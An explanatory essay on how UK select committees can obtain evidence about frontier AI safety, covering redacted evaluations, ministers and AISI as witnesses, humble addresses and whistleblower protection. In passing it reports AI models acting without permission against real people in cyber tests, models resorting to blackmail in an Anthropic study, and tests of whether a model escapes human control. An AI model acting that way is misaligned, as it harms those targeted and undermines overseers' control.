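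Anthropic refused on 4 December. White wrote in her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the findings were serious.

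White gave a single reason for all the redactions, and it has some merit. If the redacted passages describe how to speed up AI research, publishing them would help every developer do so, which is what the committee is worried about. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which consideration was behind any particular cut. A short label on each redaction, such as "training method" or "computing power", would have told MPs what kind of information was removed without helping a competitor.

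Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title. He accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety. That seems harsh, since Anthropic had voluntarily given METR access and allowed it to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

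The second request is much harder to refuse than the first. Letting eleven MPs read a report in private would not speed up OpenAI's work, so Anthropic would need a different reason, most likely that it does not trust the committee to keep the report secret. But both of Byrne's letters were requests, and Anthropic could lawfully decline either.

### Five ways to get an unpublished evaluation

Suppose the committee wants the results of an American company's internal test of whether its latest model tries to escape human control. Neither the company nor any evaluator has published them. The committee can try to obtain them in five ways.

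| Route | Legal force | Likely obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company | None | Commercial confidentiality | A refusal with reasons, or a private briefing |
| Summon its UK staff | Binding, but with only a reprimand behind it | They may not have the document | A witness without the document |
| Ask AISI | None | AISI needs the company's goodwill | General findings |
| Ask an outside evaluator | None abroad; a summons could bind one in the UK | The evaluator's agreement with the company | Conclusions without most of the evidence |
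| Ask a former employee | None abroad; a summons could bind one in the UK | Confidentiality terms, and no papers | A description of what to ask for |

The first step is to ask the company, which takes little effort and puts any refusal on the record. Anthropic's letter of 4 December gives a fair idea of the likely answer. The committee would do better to ask for a named document about a named model, and to offer confidentiality from the start. A general request for "safety information" would probably get a link to the company's website.

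If the company refused, the committee could summon someone in its London office. White signed her letter on behalf of Anthropic PBC, the American company, so she can evidently speak for it, but that does not prove she can open its test results. A London researcher who had worked on the test would be a better choice. However, Parliament would be ordering that researcher to disclose results that their employer in San Francisco had decided to withhold, and the employer could dismiss them for complying. A committee might reasonably hesitate to put a junior member of staff in that position. It could first ask the company, in public, who in Britain had access to the results, which would at least show whether a summons was worth issuing.

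AISI may have tested the same model, and its results could be better than the company's own. In an answer of 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the government mentioned AISI's strong relationships with developers, "including Anthropic", but named no model and gave no result. Committees cannot order departments to hand over papers, as a later section explains, so AISI's director, and probably his minister, would have to agree to share any results.

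Ministers can publish AISI's work quickly when it suits them. Downing Street put de Zoete and Burnikell's letter online the day after they wrote it because Burnham wanted to use it. But that letter gave a general judgement about where AI was heading. Test results for one company's product are much more awkward to release, because AISI depends on developers' consent.

METR is based in Berkeley, so a committee can only ask it for help. Even if METR wanted to help, it would have to respect Anthropic's redactions or lose its access to Anthropic, and probably to other companies. A committee could order an evaluator in Britain to hand over documents, and a contract with a developer would not cancel that order. Accenture, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, has a large British business, but an order would achieve nothing unless staff in Britain had done the work or could open the files. Developers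 could respond by choosing evaluators with no British office, which would be bad for British oversight.

An evaluator can usually describe what evidence is missing. Byrne learned from METR's table of missing evidence that important material existed and roughly what it concerned, and he could not have written his letter of 27 November without it.

A former employee is the least likely to have the document but may still be the most useful. Someone who left six months ago can remember that a test took place, what staff called it and whether the result worried them. They would be unwise to have kept a copy, and a later section covers the legal protection for people who disclose documents. But if a committee knows a document's title and date, it can ask the company for it, and the company then has to refuse that particular document if it wants to withhold it, instead of replying in general terms.

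A committee that wants a company's internal documents should first talk to former staff and evaluators, then make a specific, confidential request to the company. It should issue a summons last, and only to someone it knows has access to the documents, though the company could still refuse to hand them over.

### Evidence in private

Select committees can hear evidence in private and accept documents without publishing them. A witness who wants either should ask beforehand, because the decision belongs to the committee. Private hearings usually still produce a transcript. The committee can let the witness propose cuts before it publishes any of the transcript, or it can publish none of it.

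Leaking private evidence can be a contempt, and the House has some real power to punish it because the people most likely to leak it are its own members. In 1999 it suspended the Labour MP Ernie Ross for ten days for leaking a committee's draft report to the Foreign Secretary's office. Freedom of information law covers the Commons but has an exemption to protect parliamentary privilege, so a rival developer could not simply request a copy of the evidence.

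A company still has to rely on the committee's word, because it could not go to court to keep a report secret after handing it over. American lawyers advising an AI company will know about the Six4Three papers. To gain Anthropic's trust, the committee could agree terms in writing before it receives anything, or send members to read the report at the company's London office without taking a copy.

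The committee would then have to decide what to publish. It could publish an agreed summary or a redacted version of the document. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies under its own Act of Parliament, prints asterisks where it has removed secret material. The BIST Committee could instead say only that its members had read the full METR report and whether they thought the redactions were justified. That would help because Anthropic currently decides what to redact, and nobody outside the arrangement has checked its decisions.

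MPs would need technical advice to reach such a verdict. Committees can appoint specialist advisers, but many people who understand frontier AI research well enough have worked for one of the developers or might want to. METR acknowledged that readers of its report had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. The public would be in much the same position, and would also have to rely on the judgement of eleven MPs.

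Private evidence is also hard to use at a public hearing. A member who has read a worrying test result in a report shared in confidence cannot quote it to the company's witness without breaking the promise made to obtain it, but she could ask the minister whether he has read the report.

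## Ministers, civil servants, the AI Security Institute and regulators as witnesses

Government witnesses live in Britain and nearly always appear when a committee investigating AI safety invites them. But the committee has limited control over them, because it cannot order a minister to attend, civil servants speak on their minister's instructions, and the minister decides which papers to release.

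### Why a committee can only ask a minister

Ministers are exempt from a summons both as representatives of the Crown and as members of one House or the other. Government advisers who are peers are also exempt, as members of the Lords. In January 2002, when an MP asked about Lord Birt's work for the government, the Speaker described committees' power as covering persons "other than Members of either House" (Hansard, 2002). The same exemption would protect Lord Vallance today if a Commons committee wanted to question him about the AI Taskforce.

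The two Houses are just as careful about calling each other's members as witnesses. Under the House of Commons' *Members (attendance at Lords select committees)*, an MP asked to give evidence to a Lords committee may attend "if the Member think fit".

The only committees that can compel MPs to attend are those that investigate MPs' conduct. A House of Commons standing order dating from 1995 lets one of them order any MP to attend and produce documents. White writes in *Starmer, Mandelson and parliamentary scrutiny* that the Committee of Privileges can also compel MPs. An MP who misled the House about AI safety while a minister could therefore face compulsory questioning, but only if the House first voted to refer the matter.

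When the departmental committees began in 1979, the government rejected a proposal to let them compel ministers, arguing that only the House itself should give ministers orders. The Leader of the House promised that ministers would cooperate instead, and they mostly have. In Hansard's *Privileges Debate* (2019), Damian Collins described a presumption that witnesses should attend, "be they a Minister or not". He added that MPs can question ministers in ways they cannot question private citizens. For example, they can table written questions or ask the Speaker for an urgent question, which brings a minister to the chamber the same day.

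The Ministerial Code, the Prime Minister's rules for ministers, gives the convention some support by requiring ministers to be as open as possible with Parliament and to withhold information only when disclosure would not be in the public interest. Both Houses passed similar resolutions in 1997. However, the minister first judges what is in the public interest, and the Prime Minister enforces the code. The House could vote to order a minister to attend a committee, but a government with a majority can normally defeat such a motion.

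### Civil servants and the Osmotherly Rules

The government's guidance for officials who appear before committees is known as the Osmotherly Rules, after the civil servant who wrote the first version. The government last revised it in October 2014, according to *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010).

Under the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), civil servants give evidence "on behalf of their Ministers and under their directions". They may explain what a policy is, why the government adopted it and how well it is working. They should avoid discussing the merits of other policies or what they advised. If MPs press further, officials should reply that the question is one for the minister.

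The rules would therefore have discouraged the two senior civil servants at the October 2026 hearing from discussing whether compulsory testing was a good idea.

Ministers also choose which officials give evidence. If a committee asks for a named official, the presumption is that the minister will agree, but the minister can send someone else or offer to attend instead. If the committee insists, it can issue an order requiring the official to attend. The official would still have to follow the minister's instructions at the hearing, so the committee might not get any more information.

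In 2016 the Home Affairs Committee ejected Oliver Robbins, a senior Home Office official, from a hearing for failing to answer questions about the Border Force's budget, and its chair suggested that he might be in contempt. White doubted that the committee would report to the House a civil servant who might have been following ministers' instructions. She also noted that Parliament has never endorsed the government's view that officials appear only as ministers' representatives. MPs are free to reject that view, but the officials they question work for a government that holds it.

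Committees can still pressure officials into attending. In June 2018, Julian Lewis, then chair of the Defence Committee, told MPs that it had "very nearly got to the point of issuing a summons" before a senior official agreed to come. He credited the chair of the Liaison Committee with helping to secure the agreement (Lewis, 2018, *Leader of the House of Commons*).

Accounting officers and former officials have more freedom when they give evidence. A department's accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. MPs could therefore ask Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, whether AISI gives good value, and expect her own answer. Former officials do not represent a minister, and a committee can summon them like anyone else, though the Cabinet Office still expects them to follow its guidance when they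 describe their government work. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, appeared on the first panel in October 2026 and could discuss the merits of regulation in a way that his former colleagues on the third panel could not.

Departments should presume that they will give a committee the papers it asks for. Before refusing, a department should consider supplying the material in confidence. If it still refuses, it should explain why in terms like those of freedom of information law. A secret classification is not enough reason to refuse, though the minister must personally approve the release of anything marked secret or top secret. MPs can inspect such papers under secure conditions in the Committee Office, and staff can make numbered copies for a private meeting and collect them afterwards. The BIST Committee could offer Anthropic the same arrangement for the unredacted METR report.

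### What AISI's director can tell a committee

AISI's staff are officials, so the Osmotherly Rules apply to its director, Henry de Zoete. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, it complained that the request had gone "unconfirmed until this week" and explained that it had wanted the meeting to finish its inquiry into AI and the workforce (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). AISI was changing departments at the time, which may explain some of the delay, but hardly almost two months of it. De Zoete gave public evidence five weeks after the letter.

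In January 2026 the government declined to give a "running commentary" on AISI's testing, but it has since named several models. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that AISI had received two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Hansard). In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

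Commercial sensitivity evidently does not prevent the government from naming a model. Both times it did so, it was defending its record on AI security, and early access made it look well prepared. If a press officer can name a model for that purpose, it is hard to see why AISI's director should refuse to tell a committee at least when testing of that model began and whether AISI had enough time.

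AISI publishes some bad results. Dame Chi Onwurah cited its December 2025 report at a hearing two months later, saying that testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed a failure in its own cyber tests. OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted without permission against real people and organisations, and AISI had changed its procedures as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). De Zoete could discuss either result without disclosing anything new.

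Unpublished results are harder for MPs to examine. In a written answer in March 2026, Narayan said AISI had found "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that companies had fixed before release, and gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. MPs would probably learn more from the number of vulnerabilities that AISI reported and companies did not fix. De Zoete could give that number as a total for the year without identifying a model or helping anyone attack one.

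An answer that a company had refused access would be the most useful to MPs and the riskiest for AISI, which depends on companies' goodwill. The rules require officials to consult ministers before withholding anything a committee has requested, so de Zoete could not decide alone to withhold it. He could say that he could answer only in confidence, and the committee could then hear him in private. The committee would still decide whether to publish his evidence, so he might be cautious even in private.

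In January, the AI minister declined to answer a question about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In July, he told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among recent releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which answered the January question for two of the four companies. He did not mention xAI or Meta, though this doesn't prove that either had refused. AISI may not have asked them, or may not have considered their models advanced enough. An MP could ask about those two companies by name, and this narrower question may get a fuller answer.

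### Independent regulators

Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, are independent of ministers. The Competition and Markets Authority is a government department, but no minister heads it. A committee can summon the people who run any of the three, unless they sit in either House. For example, no Commons committee could have ordered Lord Grade to attend after he became Ofcom's chair in 2022.

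Regulators account to committees for their own decisions, while the government answers for policy. The Osmotherly Rules allow a department to discuss likely questions with a public body before a hearing, but unduly influencing the body's evidence could be a contempt of Parliament, according to Cabinet Office guidance. Committees also question the government's preferred candidates for certain public posts before they take office, a practice that began in 2008, according to the Cabinet Office's *Pre-appointment scrutiny by House of Commons select committees* (2026). Ministers can still appoint a candidate the committee opposes.

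This independence makes regulators better witnesses than civil servants on gaps in the law. A regulator can tell MPs that it lacks a power it needs, whereas AISI's director would be suggesting a different government policy if he said the same about AISI. But statutes restrict what regulators can reveal about companies they investigate, and regulators rely on the government for new powers.

Three regulators gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in its inquiry on AI. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, summarised their position when questioning Narayan in February 2026, saying that none of the three could approve a new AI product or rule that people should not use it. The exchange is in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that members and witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct.

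Narayan did not dispute her account, but replied that most regulation deals with harm after a product's release and that AISI works with companies beforehand. That leaves a gap, because AISI cannot block a product either. Some sectors are stricter. Higher-risk software sold as a medical device, for example, needs certification before release, but nobody certifies general-purpose models.

The minister described a possible gap in Ofcom's powers. The Online Safety Act covered services on which users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites, so a chatbot that fitted none of these categories could fall outside it. He called the gap a "theoretical possibility" and said most chatbot risks were already covered, but the government had still asked Parliament for powers to close it.

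### What the AI minister told MPs and peers in February

Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister, gave evidence to the human rights committee on 25 February 2026. Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design. He named none and pointed instead to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for letting software make decisions about people. Those conditions restrict how an organisation uses a system but would not stop a developer from releasing one.

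Onwurah then asked whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He said his department had examined online safety, found the gap for chatbots and acted on it, but he could not say whether regulators outside his department had done similar reviews. Onwurah suggested that he might be confident about gaps within DSIT but not elsewhere, and he replied, "I think that is right."

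This was probably the most informative answer of the hearing. Ministers regularly say that existing regulators are best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors, but that approach relies on someone checking whether the sectors leave anything out, and the minister for AI did not know whether anyone had.

When asked about putting AISI on a statutory footing, he said he saw "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform". He also welcomed the international debate's shift since the 2023 Bletchley Park summit away from long-term risks and towards harms people already experience.

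Narayan offered seven times to write to the committee. Some offers were reasonable, since other ministers were responsible for the subject. But a promise to write also ends a line of questioning, and a written answer gives the department time to choose its words. Peers then had to leave for a vote, so the chair, Lord Alton, asked him to answer the last two questions by letter as well, and wanted the reply within a week or so because the committee was about to draft its report.

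### What changed by July

On 8 July Narayan appeared before Byrne's committee alongside two business ministers. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked him whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal right to test models before release.

Narayan answered that the result mattered more than the legal mechanism. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States relied on a statute to get models before release. He said the UK was the only country outside the United States with early access to closed models from the three leading companies. He thought AISI's expertise had secured this access, and that anyone proposing a law had to explain why it would do better. He was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point.

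His argument has some force, because an American company could respond to a British testing law by launching its models late in Britain, or not at all. But he also called Britain's access "very tenuous". If he is right, Britain's success in getting access so far is weak evidence that the access will last, and a company might stop cooperating just when a test result threatened an expensive launch.

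Maynard then turned to the quality of the tests. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was too short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, citing the safety documents published with them, and offered the committee more detail. Both claims could be true, because AISI can evaluate a model without completing every test it planned. An MP would need to know which tests AISI had planned and which it had completed.

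Maynard then asked, "We cannot stop those models going out, can we?" Narayan replied, "We cannot stop those models", and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either. He thought the country needed to prepare for the risks because it could not contain them.

In February, Narayan had told Onwurah that people should not think of AI as "some radically new magical thing". He now sounded much more worried, calling its dangers "the single most important set of risks for our country". Maynard quoted a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Narayan considered that scenario improbable but said he took it very seriously. Part of the contrast arose because the two committees had asked about different things. But the later hearing also produced a clearer admission of what the government could not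 do, largely because Maynard asked short questions about particular models.

### Questions by letter

A committee can ask for more detail by letter than a minister could reasonably remember at a hearing, and the minister has less excuse for not knowing the answer. In a House of Commons letter of 4 September 2026, Onwurah asked Narayan eight questions. Four were about the Hugging Face break-in, including what the government thought the break-in meant for the UK's approach to AI safety and what the government had discussed with developers about systems that bypass their controls.

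The other four concerned Matt Clifford's two roles, at ARIA and Anthropic. She asked:

- what safeguards ensured confidence in ARIA's independence;
- which conflict-of-interest assessment had come before the decision to let him stay;
- what would stop commercially valuable information passing from ARIA to Anthropic;
- whether the government would ever consider such a conflict too serious to manage by having him step aside from particular decisions.

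The second question is the best of the four because it is about whether something happened, whereas a minister can answer the others with general assurances. ARIA is also exempt from freedom of information law, so journalists cannot use that law to request its internal papers on the subject. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

Her committee could also question Clifford directly, about both jobs at once. He had given evidence to it as ARIA's chair on 3 September 2025, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript. He is neither a minister nor a peer, so a committee could summon him if he were in the UK.

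The minister's letter to Byrne of 23 September shows that a letter can be definite about facts but vague about policy. Narayan (2026) flatly denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation, but on policy he wrote that the government was continuing "to examine carefully" how its institutions and rules should respond. Byrne could not interrupt to ask which institutions or by when, as he might have at a hearing.

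Committees can also write to security bodies that seldom discuss their work in public. The Treasury Committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI on 25 June 2026 (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The centre replied three weeks later, and the committee published both letters on 2 September.

At the July hearing, Byrne complained that a letter from one of the business ministers about a new consultation had arrived at 3.55pm, too late for MPs to study it before questioning her.

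### The humble address

The House of Commons can demand government papers that a committee cannot force ministers to hand over. It does so by passing a humble address, a motion asking the King to direct his ministers to produce them. The request no longer formally goes to the King, but it is understood that the government will comply once the House has voted, according to Erskine May's *Opposed returns* (2019).

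The Mandelson affair shows the difference between a committee's request and a humble address from the House. In November 2025 the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Chris Wormald, declined to give the Foreign Affairs Committee further information about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, citing the confidentiality of advice to the Prime Minister (Wormald, 2025, *Correspondence from the Cabinet Secretary following up on the oral evidence session*). On 4 February 2026 the House passed a humble address for the papers, and the government then published about 1,000 pages in two batches, in March and June.

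Winning the vote is the main obstacle. The opposition usually has to use one of the days when it chooses the subject for debate, and the government can vote the motion down. Even a large majority does not guarantee that the government can block the motion. White notes that Starmer, with a working majority of 165, could not prevent the February address.

The government also decides, at least at first, what to withhold. Ministers removed material from the Mandelson papers to protect national security, international relations, legal advice and junior staff, as Lisvane (2026) explains in *How Parliament rediscovered the power of the humble address*. Lisvane, a former Clerk of the Commons, thought the address had produced what MPs expected, but noted that the government had been "a willing player". The government referred more than 300 documents to the Intelligence and Security Committee, according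 to Hansard's *Lord Mandelson* (2026).

A less willing government can face a further vote. In December 2018 the House found ministers in contempt for withholding the Attorney General's legal advice on Brexit, and the government published it the next day. Theresa May's government had no majority of its own, which made both votes much easier to win.

MPs could in principle use a humble address to demand AISI's test results. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, and the House used an address to seek Cabinet Office papers in March 2022. The motion would have to identify the papers clearly, such as AISI's evaluation reports on one model and its correspondence with the developer about access. Those reports are government documents in Britain even when the developer is in San Francisco, so an address avoids the main weakness of a summons. The House's practice is to demand only papers of a public or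 official character, so a company's own test results would be a harder case unless the government held a copy.

Ministers would almost certainly object that publication would help attackers and make developers less willing to share their models. Losing developers' cooperation is a serious risk while access remains voluntary. White also worries that officials will write less down if they expect MPs to publish their papers. That would be especially harmful in a body that exists to record what its tests find.

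MPs could reduce both risks by asking for the papers to go to a committee instead of being published. The House did this in November 2017, when it ordered the government to give its studies of Brexit's economic effects to the committee on leaving the EU. A motion could similarly send AISI's reports to the BIST Committee, with anything affecting national security going first to the Intelligence and Security Committee, as happened with the Mandelson papers.

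## What protects employees who give evidence, and what witnesses owe a committee

No British court can hear a claim against an employee for what she tells a select committee about an AI company. She has much weaker protection against losing her job or her shares, and very little against a lawsuit in California. The rule that bars such claims in Britain also makes it hard to prosecute an executive who lies to the committee.

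### Article IX, contempt and the 1892 Act

Article IX of the Bill of Rights 1689 stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. This protection covers committee hearings, so a witness has the same immunity as an MP speaking in the chamber. A company can't sue her for defamation or breach of confidence over her answers, and prosecutors can't use those answers to convict her.

British courts regularly apply Article IX, which protects witnesses even when they have signed a strict contract. In 1998 Zelda Perkins, an assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, signed a confidentiality agreement that severely limited what she could say about his treatment of a colleague. Twenty years later she described the agreement in public to the Commons Women and Equalities Committee, and nobody could sue her for it.

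Article IX restrains only courts and similar bodies, so it does not stop an employer from dismissing a witness. But punishing someone for evidence they gave to a committee is a contempt of Parliament, and Evans notes that the House has found people guilty of it. In the classic case, a stationmaster named John Hood told a Commons committee in 1891 about railway workers' long hours. The Cambrian Railways dismissed him, and in April 1892 the House admonished the directors responsible, one of whom was an MP.

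Parliament passed the Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act the same year. The Act makes it a crime to threaten, punish or injure someone for giving evidence to an inquiry, including one by a committee of either House. An offender can face a fine or up to three months in prison, and the court can order compensation for the lost job, which a reprimand does not provide. On paper, the Act offers what a dismissed AI researcher would need, but according to Evans, nobody has ever invoked it.

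The Act also has an awkward exception for evidence given in bad faith. If a company argued that its former employee had lied to MPs out of spite, the court would need to examine what she told them, which Article IX seems to forbid.

Evans criticised the Committee of Privileges for proposing in 2021 to punish reluctant witnesses without updating the law that protects them. He pointed out that a witness may hold back "out of fear, rather than bad faith or insolence", and said the existing protection is vague when the person intimidating them is not a member of either House.

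### A former employee with an American contract

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a San Francisco AI company and moves to London. Her contract, governed by Californian law, forbids her to disclose confidential information. She still owns shares in the company and knows of a serious failure in testing that it has never made public. The BIST Committee invites her to give evidence.

In Britain, Article IX protects what she says at the hearing. The contract can't remove that protection, which applies whether she came voluntarily or the committee summoned her.

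Her protection weakens as soon as she leaves the room. If she repeats her account to a reporter outside, the company can sue over the interview. Even a short answer can be enough. In 2004 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, upheld a defamation judgment against Owen Jennings, a New Zealand MP who had told a newspaper that he "did not resile" from a claim he had made in parliament. That decision does not bind English courts, but they would take it seriously. Her safest reply is to refer the reporter to the transcript.

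Giving a committee documents is riskier than speaking to it. Once a committee accepts a document as evidence, it can publish the document under privilege. But the researcher must have copied the file earlier, probably at work, and the company can sue over the copying without mentioning Parliament. American law protects some people who reveal trade secrets to report a suspected crime, but only if they report it in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, which doesn't include a British MP.

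She could ask the committee to order her to produce the document. Evans knew of several witnesses who had asked for a formal order "as an insurance against legal liability", so that they could later prove they had no choice. Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires, so asking for an order is sensible, but it does not guarantee protection. Ted Kramer had an order from a committee when he handed over Facebook's emails in 2018, and the Californian judge was still angry with him.

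If the company cancelled her shares because of her evidence, the House could treat this as a contempt. But the people who made the decision would be in San Francisco, beyond the reach of the House and the 1892 Act. Losing future work would be even harder to remedy, because few companies build frontier models and any of them could ignore her application without giving a reason.

The last danger is that the employee could be sued in California, or taken to private arbitration there if her contract requires it. Article IX does not bind an American judge. Her lawyers could ask the court to respect Parliament's rules as a courtesy. Californian law also allows early dismissal of some lawsuits over statements made in legislative proceedings, but it seems untested whether this covers the House of Commons. Even if she won, the case could cost her more than she earns in a year.

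Living in London helps protect her, because an English court would probably refuse to enforce an American judgment that punished her for giving evidence to Parliament. Her British savings should therefore be safe, though her American shares would not be. If a researcher stayed in San Francisco and testified by video, the company could reach nearly everything she owned.

### What whistleblowing law covers

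Britain's 1998 whistleblowing law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, and it makes any contract term that forbids such a report unenforceable. A worker who suffers for making a protected report can claim uncapped compensation at an employment tribunal.

The report must concern something on a statutory list, which includes crimes, breaches of a legal duty, and danger to anyone's health or safety. Danger matters most for AI because Britain has no frontier AI statute. A researcher who objects to a reckless release may be unable to name a law it breaks, but she can still report it as a danger to health or safety.

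American law has generally been narrower. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety even if the employer had broken no law. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature because California's general whistleblowing statute doesn't cover such reports. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes whistleblower protection as an idea that even some people who usually oppose AI regulation can accept.

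California partly closed the gap in September 2025 with SB 53, a frontier AI law that protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, prefers the broader wording of New York's law, which covers dangers to public health and safety, in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). None of this would do much to protect a researcher who told a British committee about such risks, since SB 53 covers reports to American authorities or to people inside the company.

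The word "likely" in British whistleblowing law causes difficulty for AI safety disclosures. The law covers a danger that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, and in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. Much of the concern about frontier AI involves outcomes that even worried researchers consider improbable but catastrophic. An employee who thinks a model has a five per cent chance of causing a disaster may be describing an intolerable risk, but would struggle to call the disaster likely. She would do better to report something that has already gone wrong, such as a failed safeguard, and explain whom it endangers.

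An employee's protection also depends on whom she tells. The law makes it easier to report to certain listed bodies than to the public. Most of them are regulators, and no regulator is responsible for frontier models. MPs have been on the list since 2014, but only for subjects that one of the other listed bodies covers. Peers are not on it, so telling a Lords committee may be riskier than telling a Commons one. A researcher who works in California probably has no claim in a British tribunal, while one at Google DeepMind's London office does.

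If she had told only the committee, Article IX might even hinder her claim. A tribunal could accept that she had given evidence, but it would also need to decide whether she reasonably believed what she said, which comes close to questioning her evidence. A lawyer would probably advise her to put her concerns to her employer in writing first, so that the tribunal could rely on the letter instead.

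Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, describes a large increase in whistleblowing claims at tribunals. Experts variously attribute it to better protection, worse management and AI tools that make complaints quicker to write. The figures are of little use for judging AI companies. They also count people who have already suffered, or say they have. The main weakness of whistleblowing law is that it compensates people afterwards and does little to keep them in their jobs. In its November report, the BIST Committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers as the last of ten gaps in British AI policy.

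### Pressure not to speak

Koopman reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler told MPs on 13 October about informal pressure to play down danger. No whistleblowing law deals well with this sort of pressure, because employees learn what not to say without the company punishing anyone.

Kokotajlo has also experienced the contractual kind. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. He refused, believing it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former staff from the promise. Bad publicity for OpenAI, rather than any law, left him free to speak to MPs two years later.

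That June he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

### The invitation to Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On 16 September, Liam Byrne confirmed that the BIST Committee had asked Coxon to give evidence.

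Coxon did testify in public that autumn, but to the New York City Council. He appeared on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Representatives of the big AI companies also attended. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was.

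Coxon was not on the BIST Committee's published list of witnesses for 13 October, eight days after the New York hearing. The committee said the next day that it had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, but it was probably referring to Aengus Lynch, who led an Anthropic study in which AI models resorted to blackmail in tests. It is unclear whether Coxon declined, could not make the date or had some other arrangement with the committee.

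The committee's protection may not have helped him much anyway. By mid-September he had told the BBC that people inside AI companies were "genuinely frightened", and had made his main accusations on X, where he had no privilege. Privilege would have helped him only with facts he had not yet made public, such as what a particular test had found or who had overruled whom. Those are also the facts that MPs most need and that his former employers would be most likely to go to court over.

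### Evidence without a name

A committee can take evidence in private or publish a submission without the witness's name. It normally still knows who the witness is, so it can check where she worked and whether she could have known what she describes.

Submitting evidence without her name may be the only realistic way for a current employee to speak, but the company may still recognise her from the details that make the submission useful. Perhaps a dozen people worked on a particular safety test, and fewer attended the meeting where managers discussed the results. If she leaves out enough detail to avoid being identified, MPs may learn nothing new.

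Such evidence is also less useful to the public because outsiders can't judge whether an unnamed witness has a grudge, and the company can't properly answer an accusation that the committee won't disclose. The five per cent estimate that MPs heard second-hand in October had a similar weakness, since they could not question the person who made it.

Confidential evidence is probably most useful for helping a committee decide what to ask. If an employee tells the committee in private that the company postponed a test in June, a member can ask the company in public to list every test it postponed that year. The committee can then cite the company's answer instead of her evidence. The question has to be broad enough that the company can't work out who prompted it, but that also makes the question easier to evade.

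### Why committees seldom use the oath

The Parliamentary Witnesses Oaths Act 1871 lets a Commons committee put a witness on oath. A witness who then lies commits a crime under the Perjury Act 1911, punishable by up to seven years in prison, a much heavier penalty than the House itself could impose. Evans writes that committees rarely use the oath and that nobody has invoked the offence.

Byrne is one of the few chairs to have used the oath recently. In February 2024 his committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, swore in senior Post Office witnesses who were giving conflicting accounts of compensation for sub-postmasters. The oath makes more sense in a dispute like that, where one of the witnesses may be lying.

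Committees do not put witnesses on oath at most hearings. They rely on goodwill, and making a company's policy chief swear to tell the truth suggests that MPs expect him to lie. Swearing in one panel and not the next would look like an accusation. The oath also adds little to a witness's duty, because deliberately misleading a committee is a contempt with or without it.

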